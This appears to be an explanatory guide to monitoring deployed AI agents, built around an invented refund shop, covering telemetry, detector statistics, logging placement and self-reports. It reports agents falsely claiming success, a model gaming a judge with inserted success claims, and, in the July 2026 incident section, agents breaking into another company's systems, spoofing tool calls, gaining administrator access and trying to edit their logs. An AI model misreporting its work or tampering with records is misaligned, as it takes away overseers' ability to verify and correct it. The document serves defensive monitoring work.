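# Layered monitoring of deployed AI systems: self-reports, independent telemetry, controlled probes and feedback

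## What is being monitored and which failures count

Monitoring a deployed AI system means measuring how it behaves after release, while people depend on it. Developers usually test a system beforehand, but those tests run under controlled conditions, and a language model can respond differently to the same input on two occasions. Users also send requests that no tester thought of. The problem is worst with agents, which are AI models that carry out a task in several steps by calling tools such as databases, browsers or code. A user can at least see a chatbot's wrong answer and check it, but a customer whose agent reports a refund it failed to issue sees only the report.

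Layered monitoring treats an AI system's reports on its own work as one noisy signal. The monitoring team weighs them against records kept by other software, scores from classifiers run on those records, and planted tests with known answers.

The field is young. In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a survey of it under the number NIST AI 800-4. For that survey, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew on 87 papers and on three workshops with 33, 26 and 157 attendees, among them about 200 experts from outside government. They sorted monitoring into six categories:

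- functionality: does the system still work as intended?
- operations: is the service steady across its infrastructure?
- human factors: are the outputs good, and is the system transparent to the people using it?
- security: is it safe from attack and misuse?
- compliance: does it keep to laws and rules?
- large-scale impacts: does it promote human flourishing?

A refund that exists only in the agent's message is a functionality failure first, though it can become a compliance failure quickly enough.

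Rao and colleagues' main finding is that best practices, validated methods and even a common vocabulary are still "nascent". One attendee said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." This is evidence about what practitioners felt they lacked in the spring of 2025. The researchers tested no monitoring method, and their literature search stopped in June 2025, before most of the measurements of false reports by agents came out.

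### One run, from request to final message

Our example is an invented online shop whose agent handles refunds. Every figure about the shop is made up to keep the arithmetic easy. A customer writes that a $40 kettle arrived cracked and asks for the money back. One run is everything the agent does from that request to its final message.

The request first reaches a gateway, which is software between the customer and the model. The gateway gives the run an identifier and opens a trace, a linked, time-ordered record of the run's steps, which are called spans. The agent searches the shop's policy pages, and the search service writes a retrieval record with the query and the passages it returned. The agent looks up the order, and the order database logs the call, its arguments and the reply. Then the agent calls the refund tool. The access system records in a permission log whether this agent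 may issue a refund of this size, and the payment server adds an entry to the tool-call log. Finally, the agent writes, "I have checked our policy and refunded $40 to your card."

A self-report is any statement by an AI system about its own actions, success, uncertainty or faults. Independent telemetry consists of records written by software that the system cannot edit. If the system keeps a notes file and enters "refund call: succeeded", that entry is a self-report even if it looks like a log, because the system wrote it.

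The shop's monitoring team provides two further signals. The first comes from a policy classifier, a model trained to score a message, action or trace for breach of a stated rule. It might give the final message 0.07 for "promises a refund outside the 30-day window". The second comes from controlled probes, which make up a few of the week's requests. The team plants a request about a dummy order, knowing that the payment server will decline the refund, and checks whether the agent reports the failure and, if it does not, whether the monitors react.

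In a real company, these signals sit on different machines, often with different owners. Rao and colleagues list fragmented logging across distributed infrastructure as a barrier in its own right. The payment server may record the refund under a transaction number while the gateway records the run under a different identifier. Unless both also store a shared identifier, nobody can match the agent's statement to the payment it describes.

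### Which failures to look for

The recurring failure in the refund example is false success, where the agent says the task is done but the state of the outside system shows that it is not. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) describes an airline agent that announces a refund of $686 when the database holds no record of it. The paper also measured false success on AppWorld, a set of tasks in personal apps whose databases show whether each task was completed. Among agent designs that give an explicit completion signal, false success made up 75.8% of failures. Easier tasks had higher rates of false success because the agents claimed completion after very little exploration, so a shop should not assume that its simple refunds are safe.

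Partial completion is harder to spot. In a customer-service test from *τ-Voice* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, the agent made only one of the four required database changes. It updated the customer's profile address, then claimed to have updated the shipping addresses on her orders too. A check that tested only whether some address had changed would have missed the failure.

So the team has to write down what a finished refund looks like. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) defines success as a postcondition, a true-or-false test on the state of the world after the action that passes only if every expected effect is present. For the kettle, the test might be that a refund row exists, carries this order number, shows $40, and has the status "sent". Someone who knows the business must write the test, since no program can infer it from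 the call alone. Timing also matters, because if the ledger takes an hour to update and the check runs after a minute, a successful refund looks like a failure.

A run can also fail even if the database ends up correct. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), a paper on confidence estimates for agents, counts an enterprise task as successful only if the agent reaches the user's objective, keeps the database consistent, and follows the rules on permissions and procedure. By that standard, a correct $400 refund is a failure if the agent needed a manager's approval and never asked for it.

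Another failure is the overclaim, in which the agent reports work that the run's record shows it never did, whether or not the result is correct. For example, the agent may refund the right amount and say that it checked the policy when it never opened the policy page.

| Failure | In the refund agent | What confirms it | Where the check can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| False success | "Refunded $40", and no money moved | State of the payment database after the run | A row from another order, a partial refund, or a late update |
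| Unread sources | "I checked our policy", and the page stayed closed | Read records of the document store | Opening a page does not prove that the agent used it |
| Tool use without permission | A $400 refund above a $100 limit | Permission log, set beside the tool-call log | A limit set too loosely leaves nothing to find |
| Answer without support | "Opened items have 60 days", with no such passage | Retrieval record, compared with the answer | The passages may be out of date, so a supported answer can be false |
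| Policy breach | A promise of credit the shop does not offer | Human reviewer with the written rule | Reviewers read the same rule differently |

Evidence can be sound but concern the wrong thing. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that pushed a software fix and reported production "deployed and healthy". The health check was genuine, but it was for the previous version.

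The table's last row is the weakest because no record can show whether the failure occurred. *K-Bench* (2026), which scores agents on real scientific requests, had three model judges (general language models prompted to read a run and give a verdict) review every run. In 54.4% of runs, at least one judge tagged overclaiming, but all three did so in only 12.9%. The measured rate depends on how many judges must agree, so a team that relies on judgement to identify a failure has to set that number in advance.

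The choice of which failures to check for should depend on severity as well as frequency. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 20,574 real sessions with coding agents and identifies 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly corrected or objected to the agent. Inaccurate self-reporting occurred in 22.58% of these episodes. Damage that was hard to reverse occurred in only eleven (0.07%), but in most of those the agent crossed an explicit limit on its authority, for instance by deleting uncommitted work. A permission check may well be worth having even if it triggers only twice a year.

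### Counting the monitor's mistakes

The invented shop handles 100,000 runs a week, and 1% of them (1,000 runs) are false successes, so the base rate is 1%. Leaving the other failures aside, suppose that a monitor reads every run and raises alerts as follows.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False success | 800 correct alerts | 200 missed detections | 1,000 |
| Nothing wrong | 1,980 false alarms | 97,020 correctly left alone | 99,000 |
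| Total | 2,780 | 97,220 | 100,000 |

Recall is the share of bad runs that raise an alert, which here is 800 of 1,000, or 80%. Precision is the share of alerts that are right, which is 800 of 2,780, or about 29%. The monitor gives a false alarm on only 2% of good runs, but a reviewer checking the alerts finds nothing wrong in about seven out of ten. Overall accuracy doesn't show whether the monitor is useful, because this monitor is right on 97.8% of runs and one that never raised an alert would be right on 99%.

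The low precision comes from the base rate, and the relation is exact:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

A monitor with 80% recall and a 2% false-alarm rate has 82% precision when one run in ten is bad. At the same rates, precision drops to 4% when one run in a thousand is bad, and the team reads about 25 alerts for each real failure it finds. A stricter alarm threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more failures.

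The precision of published detectors also depends on the base rate. Yang and colleagues built a detector for false or unsupported claims in the work reports of coding agents, and it reached a precision of 90.93% and a recall of 86.98% on 2,356 claims. Of the 435 reports they annotated, 37.24% held at least one such claim, and the detector's published scores imply that about a fifth of all the claims in the test were false or unsupported. The detector wrongly flagged 2.24% of the remaining claims. With the same recall and false positive rate but a base rate of 1%, the formula gives a precision of about 28%. Nobody has measured the detector in such a setting, but a team should do this calculation before buying a monitor based on its published precision.

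The shop cannot count the 200 missed detections from its alerts. To estimate them, it needs to review an audit sample of randomly drawn runs, including runs that raised no alert. Without one, a low alert rate is hard to interpret. For example, OpenAI monitors its own internal coding agents. According to the trade outlet SecurityBrief New Zealand, the monitor covered tens of millions of runs in five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level. Many of the 1,000 came from staff who were deliberately provoking the agents. Such a low alert rate is equally consistent with rare problems and with poor recall. OpenAI also says that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, which is some evidence about recall, though only for problems that employees could notice.

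All of this assumes that someone can find out the truth about a run. Rao and colleagues report that after deployment the correct labels are often late, expensive or unavailable. The refund shop has less of this problem because it can settle most cases from its ledger within days.

They also name drift as a barrier. The data or the system's performance changes over time, and the change is hard to detect. Drift can even make a monitor seem better. Suppose the payment provider changes its software and false successes triple, to 3% of runs. The same monitor's precision then rises from 29% to 55%. Reviewers would find the alerts much more useful that week, even though the monitor missed 600 bad runs instead of 200.

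### Why a self-report is wrong

Different causes can lead an agent to report a refund that never happened, and the cause determines which other signals are still trustworthy.

An agent's false report may be an honest mistake. In *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, an agent had to turn off a user's automatic email reply. It sent the word "False" as text where the system expected a true/false value, and the system treated any non-empty text as "on". The automatic reply stayed on, but the call returned no error, and the agent reported success, quoting the returned value and the timestamp as evidence. Such mistakes make the self-report, and any confidence the agent attaches to it, less reliable. They can also make the tool-call log less reliable, because it shows a call that went through. Asking the agent again is unlikely to help when everything it has seen points to success.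 Checking the final state catches the fault, and so does a controlled probe, because an agent that is merely mistaken has no reason to behave differently in a test.

Training can also teach an agent to look successful. If an evaluator gives credit for confident claims of completion without checking the records, training on its scores rewards those claims. Tang and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of the problems in their sessions even as the overall rate of problems fell. Yang and colleagues cite a clearer case, in which Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that simulates an agent's environment, learned to insert assurances of success into the tool outputs it predicted. This raised its scores from a model judge but did not change its accuracy.

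This explanation is tentative, because Tang and colleagues offer it as one possible reading and the log did not reveal the cause in 48.17% of the self-reporting episodes. Judges also differ in how easily such claims persuade them. Yang and colleagues mention an experiment in which constant persuasive answers with no task content won less than 1% of comparisons. Where the explanation holds, the payment ledger is unaffected, but model judges become suspect along with the self-report. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* found that these judges rewarded the same surface signals that accompany false success, such as long and complicated sequences of actions.

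Deliberate concealment is the hardest cause to establish. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, a preprint by an independent researcher, Shkolnikov (2026) imagines a program that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit the trade. A quarter of the time, it trades and denies it. The denial looks like a lie, but nothing in the program aims to mislead anyone. Shkolnikov calls an output deceit only if it misrepresents the information the system has and is intended both to mislead and to achieve an objective. The scoring rubric in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) similarly counts a wrong answer as ordinary error unless there is separate evidence of an attempt to mislead.

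One way to look for that evidence is to ask the model. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of persuasion and deception between agents, asks the model afterwards whether it made statements it believed false at the time. The study treats the false claims the model acknowledges as a lower bound on deliberate deception, and the rest as an upper bound on hallucination, meaning falsehood without intent. Shkolnikov's argument casts doubt on both bounds. The question becomes part of the text the model processes, so the answer is a new output and need not reflect any earlier state. If a model "confesses" to deception when it actually hallucinated, the count of deceptions will be too high and the count of hallucinations too low.

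Concealment would weaken nearly everything that depends on the agent's cooperation: the self-report, the answers to follow-up questions, and classifiers that read only what the agent writes. It would also weaken controlled probes if the agent could recognise them. Rao and colleagues list the detection of deceptive behaviour as a barrier for this reason, and NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary page, describes the detection methods as underexplored. The passages they cite mostly warn of what a system could do and give no rate of deception for deployed agents. Claim checks compare a self-report with the telemetry that should exist if it were true. They can also miss deception, because a true statement can mislead. "I have submitted your refund request" passes the check even if the payment server then declined the request.

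The refund shop can still learn from the direction of the errors. Shkolnikov compares falsehoods that bring the system an advantage with falsehoods that bring none. The shop could likewise compare how often the agent reports success for a refund that failed with how often it reports failure for a refund that went through. Similar rates would point to plain error. A much higher rate of false success reports would suggest that something favours them, but a tool that returns "OK" too readily would have the same effect, so the team has to check what the tool returned before it blames training. To conclude that the agent is concealing failures, the team would have to show that the false reports depend on whether the recipient can be misled, for example that they become rarer when the agent has been told that someone will check the ledger.

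## Recording what the system did, outside its own control

To catch the agent reporting a refund it never issued, the shop needs a record that the agent did not write. The team has to decide what to store about each step and which machine should store it.

### Spans and the fields to keep

Each span in a trace holds its own identifier, the identifier of its parent (the step that started it), a start and end time, and a set of named fields. It also holds the trace identifier, which is the same for every span in the run. Software can use the parent identifiers to rebuild the run as a tree, with the run at the root and the model and tool calls below it. This works across machines only if each service sends the identifiers with its request and the receiving service copies them into its own span.

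OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common names for these fields so that one monitoring tool can read spans from different suppliers' software. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers model calls, retrievals and tool calls, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers handovers to other agents. The table compares the April 2026 versions of both documents with what the refund shop should keep.

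| Step | What to keep | OpenTelemetry fields | What the shop must switch on or add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model call | Model requested, model that answered, messages in and out, reason for stopping, error | `gen_ai.request.model`, `gen_ai.response.model`, `gen_ai.input.messages`, `gen_ai.output.messages`, `gen_ai.response.finish_reasons`, `error.type` | Switch on the messages |
| Tool call | Name, arguments, result, status, caller's identity | `gen_ai.tool.name`, `gen_ai.tool.call.id`, `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`, `gen_ai.tool.call.result`, `error.type` | Switch on arguments and result; add the caller's identity and the business status |
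| Retrieval | Query, document identifiers and versions, ranks, text passed to the model | `gen_ai.retrieval.query.text`, `gen_ai.retrieval.documents` (an identifier and a relevance score for each) | Switch on both; add versions and the text passed on |
| Handover to a subagent | Which agent, which version, the instruction, the parent span | `gen_ai.agent.id`, `gen_ai.agent.name`, `gen_ai.agent.version`, `gen_ai.input.messages` | Switch on the messages; add the authority that the subagent received |

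The last column is long because OpenTelemetry advises software not to capture instructions, inputs or outputs by default. That default is reasonable because such content is often sensitive and bulky. But a shop that keeps the default will know that the agent called `issue_refund` and that the call took 0.4 seconds, but not the order or the amount, so nobody could check the claim "refunded $40" against that record. The team should at least record the arguments and results of every tool that moves money.

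Recording document versions and the passages passed to the model lets a reviewer judge an answer by the information the model had. Suppose the shop shortens its return window from 60 days to 30 on a Tuesday. An answer of "60 days" was right on Monday, but a reviewer who reads it on Wednesday without a version number will mark it wrong. The search service may also return ten passages while the agent's software passes only the first three to the model to save space. A list of retrieved documents would then include material the model never received.

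*Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how agent systems fail, includes misuse of delegated credentials and actions under an unverified identity among the security failures. If the refund agent, its subagents and the human staff all share one service account, the permission log shows the same name beside every refund, so each of them needs a separate credential. The access system should fill in the log's caller identity field, because a name that the agent types into a request is a self-report.

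The field names are still unsettled. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved these conventions to their own repository in June 2026, and that on 21 August they still had "Development" status and no official release. Greptime (2026), a vendor of monitoring software, lists changes in every version from 1.37 to 1.41. For example, version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, and version 1.40 added the retrieval span. An alert rule that looks for the old name will find nothing after an upgrade. Two services run by the same team can also use different formats, since OpenTelemetry tells suppliers whose software follows version 1.36 or earlier to keep the old format unless the user opts in to the new one. The team should pin all its services to one version and check after each upgrade that the fields still arrive.

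### Four places to record

A team can place its recorder in the agent's process, at the gateway, at the tool's server or in the operating system. The location determines what the recorder can capture and whether the agent could interfere with it.

| Where the recorder runs | What it captures | What it misses | Could the agent alter the record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's process | Prompts, reasoning text, internal method calls, arguments, errors | Code that the recorder does not wrap, and everything the payment server does after the request leaves | Yes, if it can run code in that process or write to its log files |
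| Gateway | Every model and tool request that passes through it, with the reply | Requests that take another route, and work inside the agent or the tool | Not without control of the gateway, though the agent writes the contents of its requests |
| Tool's server | The request on arrival, the credential, and the change to the database | Requests that never arrive, other tools, and the agent's reasoning | Only through a flaw in the tool or with administrator rights |
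| Operating system | Programs started, files opened, network connections | What those events mean for the business, and anything on another machine | Not as an ordinary program, but possibly with administrator rights |

*AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes an in-process recorder, a Python package that wraps the agent's public methods. When the agent calls a method, the wrapper writes a "start" event with a summary of the arguments and then runs the method. If the method returns, the wrapper writes a "complete" event with the duration and a summary of the result. If it raises an exception, the wrapper writes an "error" event and passes the exception on. The package also extracts any marked reasoning text from the model's reply, and it patches common web and database libraries so that calls to outside systems produce spans. All these events share a trace identifier, so a reviewer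 can follow a run from a line of reasoning to the database query that came after it.

That level of detail is the main argument for recording inside the process. AlSayyad and colleagues object that defences placed at a proxy, which is roughly where the gateway sits, give little insight into why an agent acted. They may well be right about debugging, but their paper reports no measurements of overhead, coverage or resistance to tampering. The wrapper also treats a method as failed only if it raises an exception. If the refund method catches a timeout itself and returns the text "please try again later", AgentTrace will log "complete". The package only appends to its log files, but other code running under the same account could still rewrite them.

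Recording in the operating system avoids that problem but captures less of what the actions mean. AlSayyad and colleagues cite AgentSight, which matches prompts to events in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and they say methods of this kind reveal little about what the agent intends. Kernel records are valuable for a coding agent that can start programs and delete files, because it can do damage without calling any named tool. The refund agent does nearly all its work on other companies' servers, so its kernel record would show little more than a series of encrypted connections.

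The payment server has the best record of a refund, because it sends the money. It doesn't record the conversation, though, so the refund shop also needs the gateway's record. The gateway should create the shared identifiers and attach them to each request, because an agent that chose its own could reuse an old one or leave it out, even by mistake.

Recording a self-report outside the agent's control does not make the report independent evidence. If the agent updates its notes file through the gateway, the gateway's log shows only that the agent sent those words, not that they are true.

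### Evidence that agents will alter their records

An incident in July 2026 strengthened the case for keeping logs outside an agent's control, even though an honest but mistaken refund agent has no reason to touch them. Agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from the research group Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the agents' transcripts.

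METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found clear evidence of spoofed tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%. In a spoofed call, the transcript shows something other than what happened. All the cases the investigators saw were small tests. They expect the true number to be somewhat higher, because their classifier missed several cases they later found by other means.

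The 7% comes only from transcripts of agents that had joined an unsanctioned message board, where many were looking for ways to cheat on the evaluation, so it is not a rate for agents in general. In the cases METR saw, the agents wanted to fool an automated scorer, not a human reader. They also had far more freedom than a refund agent that has four tools and cannot run code. The narrower lesson for the shop is that an agent under pressure to look successful may try to edit its own record, so a transcript should not be the only evidence of what a tool did.

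METR also reports that some agents realised they could edit or delete log files in their container, the closed-off environment in which they ran. They correctly concluded that these files were not the authoritative record, but some tried to edit or delete them anyway. The investigators could still read a copy that OpenAI held elsewhere.

Records kept by different organizations can also confirm each other. Hugging Face reported that it cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and METR found the same thing in OpenAI's transcripts. For the refund shop, the equivalent is the payment provider's ledger, which the shop's software cannot write to directly.

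An outside recorder is independent only to the extent that the agent can't control it or change its records. According to METR, agents in the July incident obtained administrator access to a package repository that OpenAI ran for them. If the refund agent's credential can also delete entries from the payment log, that log belongs in the same category as the agent's notes file.

### A refund run in which the payment call times out

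Here is the trace of the invented kettle run on a day when the payment provider is slow. The gateway times out any tool call that gets no reply within 30 seconds. Times are in seconds from the start of the run.

| Span | Parent | Written by | Start | Duration | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. `invoke_agent refund-agent` | none | Gateway | 0.0 | 37.5 | Agent version 4.2; no error |
| 2. `chat` | 1 | Gateway | 0.0 | 1.8 | Model asks for a policy search |
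| 3. `retrieval refund-policy` | 1 | Search service | 1.8 | 0.3 | Query "cracked on arrival"; document 17, version 6 |
| 4. `chat` | 1 | Gateway | 2.1 | 1.5 | Model asks for the order |
| 5. `execute_tool get_order` | 1 | Order database | 3.6 | 0.2 | Order 1182, kettle, $40 |
| 6. `chat` | 1 | Gateway | 3.8 | 1.5 | Model asks for a refund |
| 7. `execute_tool issue_refund` | 1 | Gateway | 5.3 | 30.0 | Order 1182, $40; `error.type` = `timeout`; no result |
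| 8. `chat` | 1 | Gateway | 35.3 | 2.2 | Finish reason `stop`; final message to the customer |

The final message reads, "I have checked our policy and refunded $40 to your card."

The `error.type` field on span 7 reveals the failure. The missing result is weaker evidence. OpenTelemetry defines `gen_ai.tool.call.result` as the value a tool returns if the call succeeds, so the field is empty after a failure, but it is also empty whenever the team has left content capture off.

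Everything else in the trace looks normal. The model's last call ended with `stop`, which means only that the model finished writing. Span 1 has no error because the agent continued after the timeout and ran to the end. A dashboard that counts failures by the whole run's status would therefore count this run as a success. Wang and colleagues make the same point about coding agents, noting that a software build may finish running and still produce a broken program.

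The timeout also doesn't prove that the customer got no money. It shows only that the gateway received no reply within 30 seconds. The request may have been lost, the payment server may have rejected it, or the server may have paid but its reply never arrived. An agent that retries after a timeout could therefore refund the kettle twice. In this run, the payment server logged the request at 5.4 seconds, but its ledger still had no refund for order 1182 the next morning, so the message was a false success. If the money had gone out, the message would have been true only by luck, because nothing the agent had received supported it.

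A declined payment is easier to miss than a timeout. If the payment server replies "declined, card closed", the software treats the call as successful and leaves `error.type` empty. The only sign of failure is the text of the result, which the default settings don't capture. The shop should add its own field, such as `refund.status`, and have the gateway copy its value from the payment server's reply.

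### How recording fails, and how to notice

A missing span leaves no trace of itself, so the team cannot find gaps by looking at spans alone. It needs a count from a different source, and the tool's server can provide one:

coverage = tool-server events that match a span ÷ all tool-server events

An event in the payment server's log matches a span if both contain the same tool-call identifier. If the server logs 80,000 refund requests under the agents' credentials in one week and 77,600 of them match a span, coverage is 97%. Refunds that human staff issue don't belong in the count, which is another reason to give each caller its own credential.

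A serious gap is still possible at 97% coverage. If a subagent handles the 2,400 refunds above $100 and none of its spans arrive, coverage is 100% for small refunds and zero for the refunds most likely to break the permission rule. The team should calculate coverage separately for each tool, agent and range of amounts. It should also look for refund spans with no matching event at the payment server. Some of those calls will have failed on the network, but others might never have happened. A match proves only that both records exist, so the team should also compare the amounts and order numbers.

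Lost trace identifiers are a common cause of low coverage. They show up as spans without a parent, traces with a single step, and server events with an empty identifier field. Siddharth, Garai and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability*, describe an IBM system in which each agent writes its own log. To follow one request, an engineer has to join the logs of all the agents it reached. The researchers note that passing the trace identifiers in the messages between agents would make this unnecessary.

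The same system shows how a subagent's work can go unrecorded. Siddharth and colleagues list only five of its six agents as starting the recording software. The one they omit generates schemas for GraphQL, a language for requesting data from other software. In a trace, such an agent appears as a handover with nothing beneath it, or as a long gap between two steps of the parent. Its requests still reach the tool's server, where they lower the coverage figure. In advice published by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), a team that runs agents in production says it records each subagent's work as child spans of the run that called it.

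Truncated results can make a correct answer look unsupported when someone later checks it against its sources. AgentTrace keeps summaries of results, and OpenTelemetry lets software shorten messages before storing them. If an answer relies on the 30-day rule at character 2,400 but the record stops after 2,000 characters, the reviewer won't find the rule. Several stored results with exactly the same length are a good sign of truncation. Storing the original length beside the shortened text shows whether anything was cut.

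Outages of the monitoring system also lose data. The team in the CNCF post sends spans in batches from memory so that the agent never waits for that system, and the service stays up during an outage. This is sensible for most spans, and the loss is easy to recognise because spans from every agent disappear at the same moment while server events continue. It would not be sensible to risk losing the record of the refund itself, so the payment server should write the log entry and the ledger row in one database transaction, which ensures that neither can exist without the other.

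Storing every trace is expensive, so many teams keep only a sample. If the shop keeps a random 10%, it will still have about 100 of the week's 1,000 false successes, which is enough to estimate the rate. But sampling can easily miss rare events. If two serious permission breaches happen in a year, there is an 81% chance (0.9 × 0.9) that the shop discards the traces of both.

A sampler that decides at the start of a run whether to keep it cannot pick out the runs that will fail. OpenTelemetry recommends supplying fields such as the operation type, provider and model early for this decision, but not `error.type`, because its value is not yet known. A sampler that waits until the run is over can use the error field to keep failed runs, but it has to hold every span until then. It will also miss false successes that raise no error, such as the declined payment.

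Keeping every run with an error also distorts the statistics. Suppose 2,000 of the shop's 100,000 weekly runs contain an error field, and the sampler keeps all of those and 10% of the other 98,000. The store then holds 11,800 runs, and 17% of them have errors, compared with 2% of all runs. To correct for this, the team has to record each run's probability of being kept and count each run from the 10% group as ten.

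For the refund shop, the cheapest safe arrangement is probably to keep a sample of the bulky model conversations and every event from the payment server and the permission log. Those events are small, and the shop needs them to calculate coverage. The agent under observation should not help choose which traces are kept. Siddharth and colleagues' system includes an agent that recommends which traces to discard to save money, and it asks the user before applying a policy.

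Incomplete records can change an investigation's findings. METR's team significantly expanded and revised its report after OpenAI supplied more transcripts, and even the final set lacked a small fraction of the agents' activity. A monitoring team can find gaps in its own records earlier by planting faults and checking whether each one produces the expected span.

### Privacy, access and retention

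A trace detailed enough to check refunds also contains personal data. Customers put names, addresses and sometimes card numbers into their messages, and tool results may contain passwords or access keys. The CNCF post recommends cleaning sensitive tool output before logging it, since people will search the log during every incident review.

Redaction has to be selective. A filter that masks every long string of digits will remove card numbers, but it may also remove order numbers. For a refund, the shop can delete the customer's name and address and keep the order number, the amount, the status and the identifiers that link the spans. It should redact the data before it leaves the recording machine, because copies spread quickly through backups and search indexes.

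If the team needs to compare text without storing it, it can keep a hash, which is a short fingerprint calculated from the text. The same text always gives the same hash, and nobody can run the calculation backwards. If the hash of the policy passage in the retrieval log matches the hash of the passage in the model's input, the model received that passage unchanged.

However, hashes protect short values poorly. There are only 100,000 possible amounts between one cent and $1,000, so anyone with a laptop can hash them all and find the match. A keyed hash, which mixes a secret into the calculation, prevents this as long as the key stays secret. Reviewers also can't judge the meaning of hashed text, such as whether the agent promised credit that the shop doesn't offer.

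Some products use hashes to detect changes to the log. In *TRACCIA*, Naik, Saroj and colleagues (2026) describe their company's tool, which builds on OpenTelemetry and stores traces in a hashed ledger as evidence for regulators. If someone later changed an entry, it would no longer match its hash, unless they could replace the hash too. A matching hash does not guarantee that the entry was true when it was recorded, so the ledger would also preserve a false result stored by a recorder inside the agent's process.

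Access rights should follow the same separation. The gateway and the tool servers need permission to add entries, but not to change or delete them. Reviewers need permission to read entries, and the system should log what they read. The agent doesn't need permission to read or write entries. The full text of conversations can be kept in a separate store that fewer people can read, linked to the trace by an identifier, so that an engineer investigating slow payments never has to open a customer's complaint.

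European law sets a minimum period for keeping the logs of some AI systems. Naik and colleagues map their records to several articles of the EU's AI Act, three of which concern logs. As adopted in 2024, the Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (Article 12). Providers, the companies that develop such systems or sell them under their own name, must keep the logs that are under their control (Article 19), and so must deployers, the organisations that use the systems (Article 26(6)). Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.

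These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules.

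The refund agent is probably not a high-risk system, since handling returns is not on the list. It could become one if the shop let it decide which customers may pay in instalments, because the list includes judging a person's creditworthiness. For the refund agent alone, the stronger constraint is the EU's general data protection law, which forbids keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires. The shop might delete conversation text after 30 days and keep the order number, amount and status for as long as customers can still dispute a payment.

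## Getting the system to report on itself

The trace of the kettle run shows that the payment call timed out after 30 seconds, but not why the agent then wrote that it had refunded $40. The agent may have overlooked the error, misread it, or guessed that the payment had gone through. If the shop asks the agent, its answer may explain this and may mention things that no log contains, such as a permission the agent needed and didn't have. Because the answer is a self-report, the team can use it to decide where to look, but not to establish whether the customer got the money.

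### Five ways to ask

| Form | When the shop asks | Extra cost | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final status | In the last message of every run | Almost none | Whether the agent claims success |
| Progress report | At set points during the run | A few words per message, and software to read them | Where a run stalled, and which steps supposedly remain |
| Stated confidence | Before, during or after the run | One short question | Which runs to review first |
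| Fault-reporting tool | Whenever the agent meets a listed problem | A tool description in every prompt, and a call for each report | Broken tools, missing permissions, workarounds |
| Structured account | After the final message | A further model response, with the whole run as input | Instructions the agent admits breaking, and points it was unsure about |

With 100,000 runs a week, the shop may not want to pay for a structured account of each one. It could request accounts for all refunds above $100 and for a random 5% of the other runs. The random sample would show how often an account exposes a problem in a run that looked fine.

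### Progress reports depend on when the agent gives them

Software often acts on what an agent reports about its progress. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) examined 17 widely used agent frameworks and found that 13 rely on a signal from the model to decide whether a run should continue or stop.

The researchers then measured how accurate such signals are. They began with τ²-bench, a test in which an agent helps simulated customers with telecom or retail problems, and told the agent to end every message to the customer with a tag giving the stage of the task. The four tags indicated that the agent still needed information, was ready to act, had changed something but not finished, or had finished. To find the correct tag, the researchers replayed the conversation in a fresh copy of the environment and read its state before looking at the agent's tag. Before any change,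 the state alone cannot show whether the agent still needs information or is ready to act, so they accepted either tag.

Eleven set-ups, each a model with particular settings, ran the full set of telecom tasks. Four mostly didn't follow the instruction and tagged no more than about a tenth of their messages. The other seven tagged at least 93%. Those seven included four generations of OpenAI models, and the table gives the percentage of these OpenAI models' reports that named the right stage.

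| Model | Before acting | Mid-task | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6 | 5.8 | 88.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4 | 11.5 | 87.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5 | 42.3 | 67.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6 | 100.0 | 48.1 |

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 nearly always reported the wrong stage in the middle of a task. In the set-ups that did worst mid-task, including these two, most wrong tags named a stage the task had already left, and 10–18% marked the task complete too early. Astra made no mid-task errors but often reported finished tasks as unfinished. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash showed the same pattern, with about 64% correct after completion. The word "completed" may partly explain this. Some tasks end when the agent hands the customer over to a human, and Astra never called those complete. On the other tasks, it reported completion only after the customer had said something like "it works now".

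Wang and colleagues warn against reading these figures as a ranking, because the settings differed between models. The figures for Sol and Astra also depend on a correction, because the original parser rejected replies wrapped in JSON, a structured data format. Sol wrapped about a third of its tagged replies this way and Astra wrapped all of them, so Astra scored zero at every stage under the parser's strict count. When a system's progress reports suddenly drop to zero, the parser is therefore the first thing to check.

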